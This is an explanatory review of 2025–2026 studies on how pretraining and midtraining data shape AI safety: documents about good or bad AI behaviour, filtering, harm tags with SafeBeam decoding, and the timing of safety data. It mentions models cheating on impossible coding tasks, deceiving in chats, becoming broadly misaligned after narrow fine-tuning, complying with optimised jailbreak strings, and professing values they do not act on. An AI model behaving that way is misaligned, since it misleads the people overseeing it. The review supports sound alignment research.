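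The model with bad AI behaviour added throughout pretraining had the highest rate of such behaviour among the four main base models, but after post-training its rate was well below that of the model trained on ordinary data. A higher rate in a base model therefore doesn't guarantee a higher rate in the assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

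Guessing gives a misalignment rate of 50% on this test, so the ordinary base model's 44.7% is weak evidence that it was inclined to misbehave. It was also the model most prone to choosing an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose by position would score exactly 50%. Position bias could therefore make the ordinary model look worse than the filtered one even if their preferences were the same. A rate as low as 9.2% requires a consistent preference for the good option, so position bias can't explain it.

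### Adding the documents late

To test timing, Tice and colleagues also added documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra 1 billion tokens of training after it. Each late version used about 500 million tokens of artificial text, compared with 5.5 billion when they added it throughout. In the base models, adding less text later had a greater effect in both directions than adding more throughout.

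Post-training changed the ranking. The model trained on documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining now did best, but only by 2 points over the model trained on them at the end. Each version had a single training run and the doses differed by a factor of 11, so we can't conclude from this lead that the effects of early exposure last longer. Late documents about bad behaviour made the assistant about 6 points worse than the ordinary one, whereas spreading the same kind of text through pretraining had made it better.

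Tice and colleagues saved checkpoints every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining. Most models reached their final misalignment rate early in this stage. In the model with bad behaviour added throughout, the rate fell sharply by the first of these checkpoints, although the share of such text hadn't changed. The researchers have no explanation for this drop. Midtraining included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the models may also have been learning how to answer this kind of test.

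### How far the effect reaches

The matched documents closely resemble the test because both describe an AI choosing between a safe action and a tempting bad one, as do the test questions without matching documents. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction about kind and loyal AIs during midtraining, the misalignment rate fell far less. They say the similarity between documents and test may be the main reason for the difference. The matched documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion.

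The effect survived further training on harmless data. After 729 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, the post-trained models had roughly the same misalignment rates as before. But documents about good behaviour did not protect against emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four main models broadly misaligned.

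Added data can also share text with the test questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines safety data added at the very end of pretraining. Of its 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 196 overlapped with the source of the safety data, 185 of them word for word. The final results exclude these prompts. The overlap was under 2% on two other test sets. The main version of the training cycled through the safety data more than twice, so the study repeated it with a single pass and still found most of the effect.

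OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a larger and more realistic system. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens about good or bad AI behaviour. They then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than the smaller models had.

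The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, including tests for deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. In chat tests, both copies generally did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in them behave well. This would fit the result for the smaller model that was trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining and became a better assistant. But OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining, so its result doesn't rule out a longer-lasting effect from text spread throughout pretraining.

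In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides such text. They invented a shipping world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a base model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%.

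Pretraining-style text had given the two versions their knowledge of the charter and their stated values, and a small amount of fine-tuning determined which motive governed their choices. Both still knew the charter equally well and spoke of it with similar approval, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also did less for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Compliance with such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In another model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT came next, but by only 8 when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Their main experiments used one artificial world and mostly a single run per condition.

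Other results are more favourable. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, can improve its conduct in unfamiliar agentic tests. Those gains can persist through reinforcement learning. Such documents can therefore shape a large model, but their effect depends heavily on their content and on later training.

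### Filtering and rewriting harmful text

Other experiments concern harmful requests from users rather than an AI's own schemes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. A language model rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their risks and context. It turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about why the request was wrong.

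They also inserted a special tag at about 5% of positions in harmful text. The tag lets developers use a decoding method called SafeBeam. While the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

The base model pretrained on ordinary data complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained base model. After instruction tuning that included refusals, every model complied with very few harmful requests, and the difference nearly disappeared. Comparing the models only up to this stage would have suggested that the pretraining data hardly mattered.

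The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third down adds one change to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
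| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect how firmly a later safety behaviour holds, even when two assistants seem equally safe at first. The last step combines a change to training with a change to decoding, so the full drop isn't due to pretraining data alone. But the tags did need to be in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction tuning, compliance after the maths training was about 30%.

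The refusals are conversations much like those in ordinary safety training, but used at an earlier stage. Their success shows that the effects of early refusal training can last, but not that a model would learn to refuse from normal web text.

Filtering alone made the model less safe here, whereas removing text about AI lowered misalignment in the previous experiment. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn to handle harmful content it has never seen. The effect of filtering also depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which 6.9B models trained without text related to biological weapons did not acquire the targeted knowledge, which was hard to bring out even with adversarial fine-tuning. Detailed technical facts are hard to work out from unrelated text, but recognising a harmful request depends on more general knowledge, which filtering can weaken.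 In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues add that a model can combine harmless knowledge into unsafe behaviour, so clean data may not be enough. They propose inserting short safety reflections throughout pretraining text.

### When to start adding safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data and the same size of model to test when to introduce safety data. They introduced it after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. Until then, the models trained only on text that the filter had rated safe. Another model trained only on such text for the whole run.

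Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The best starting point depended on whether they used this method or SafeBeam:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further maths training | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreak text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

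These are the conclusions of the February 2026 version. The summary of the first version, from January, said that earlier starts generally gave more robust models. The February conclusions are better supported, because starting at 0% was usually not best under ordinary decoding. One caption in the February version still gives 0% or 20% as the best start for the maths test, so those two results may be close. SafeBeam works best with an early start except in the last row's test, where an algorithm searched for a string of text that would make each model comply.

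Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety data better once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. SafeBeam instead relies on a precise association between the tag and harmful text, which more training could strengthen. Their probe results fit this explanation. A linear probe separated safe from harmful text best in models that had seen the tags from the start, while starting early without tags improved the separation only slightly. The model with the best separation was therefore often not the safest under ordinary decoding.

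The experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. A model that starts on the modified mixture at 0% of the run trains on 600 billion tokens of it, while one that starts at 60% trains on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That rules out a simple rule that more is better, but the same pattern would appear if an intermediate amount worked best. Moving a fixed amount of the mixture to different parts of the run would settle this.

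### The best time to intervene and the time of onset

These results don't show when a safety-relevant property begins. A 20% start can work best even if the model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless text at some other point in pretraining. Because every version kept its safety data until the end, the comparison also can't identify a period when the model was especially easy to influence.

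A property can begin early and remain easy to change. In Olmo 3, usable directions for harmful personas appeared very early in pretraining. In the 6.9B models, training on 500 million tokens of documents after midtraining cut the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 0.9%. These results come from different models and measures, but a model could represent good and bad characters for almost all of pretraining and still learn very late which one to expect from an AI.

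The best time to add data also depends on what training follows. The model has less time to forget text added near the end of pretraining before the base model is tested, which could explain the text's large effect at that point even if the model was no more receptive to it. Post-training may then weaken that effect more than it weakens something the model learned over a longer period.

Researchers could study onset and receptiveness together by training copies of successive checkpoints on the same small set of documents about AI behaviour, with the same ordinary text and learning rate. They would measure each copy straight away and again after identical further training. They would also need a control set of unrelated facts, because early checkpoints may learn any document poorly. The documents about AI behaviour might begin to affect the model's choices only after a certain checkpoint,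 even though much earlier checkpoints could learn the unrelated facts. In that case, the model had probably just acquired something it needed to connect what it read about AI with its own role.
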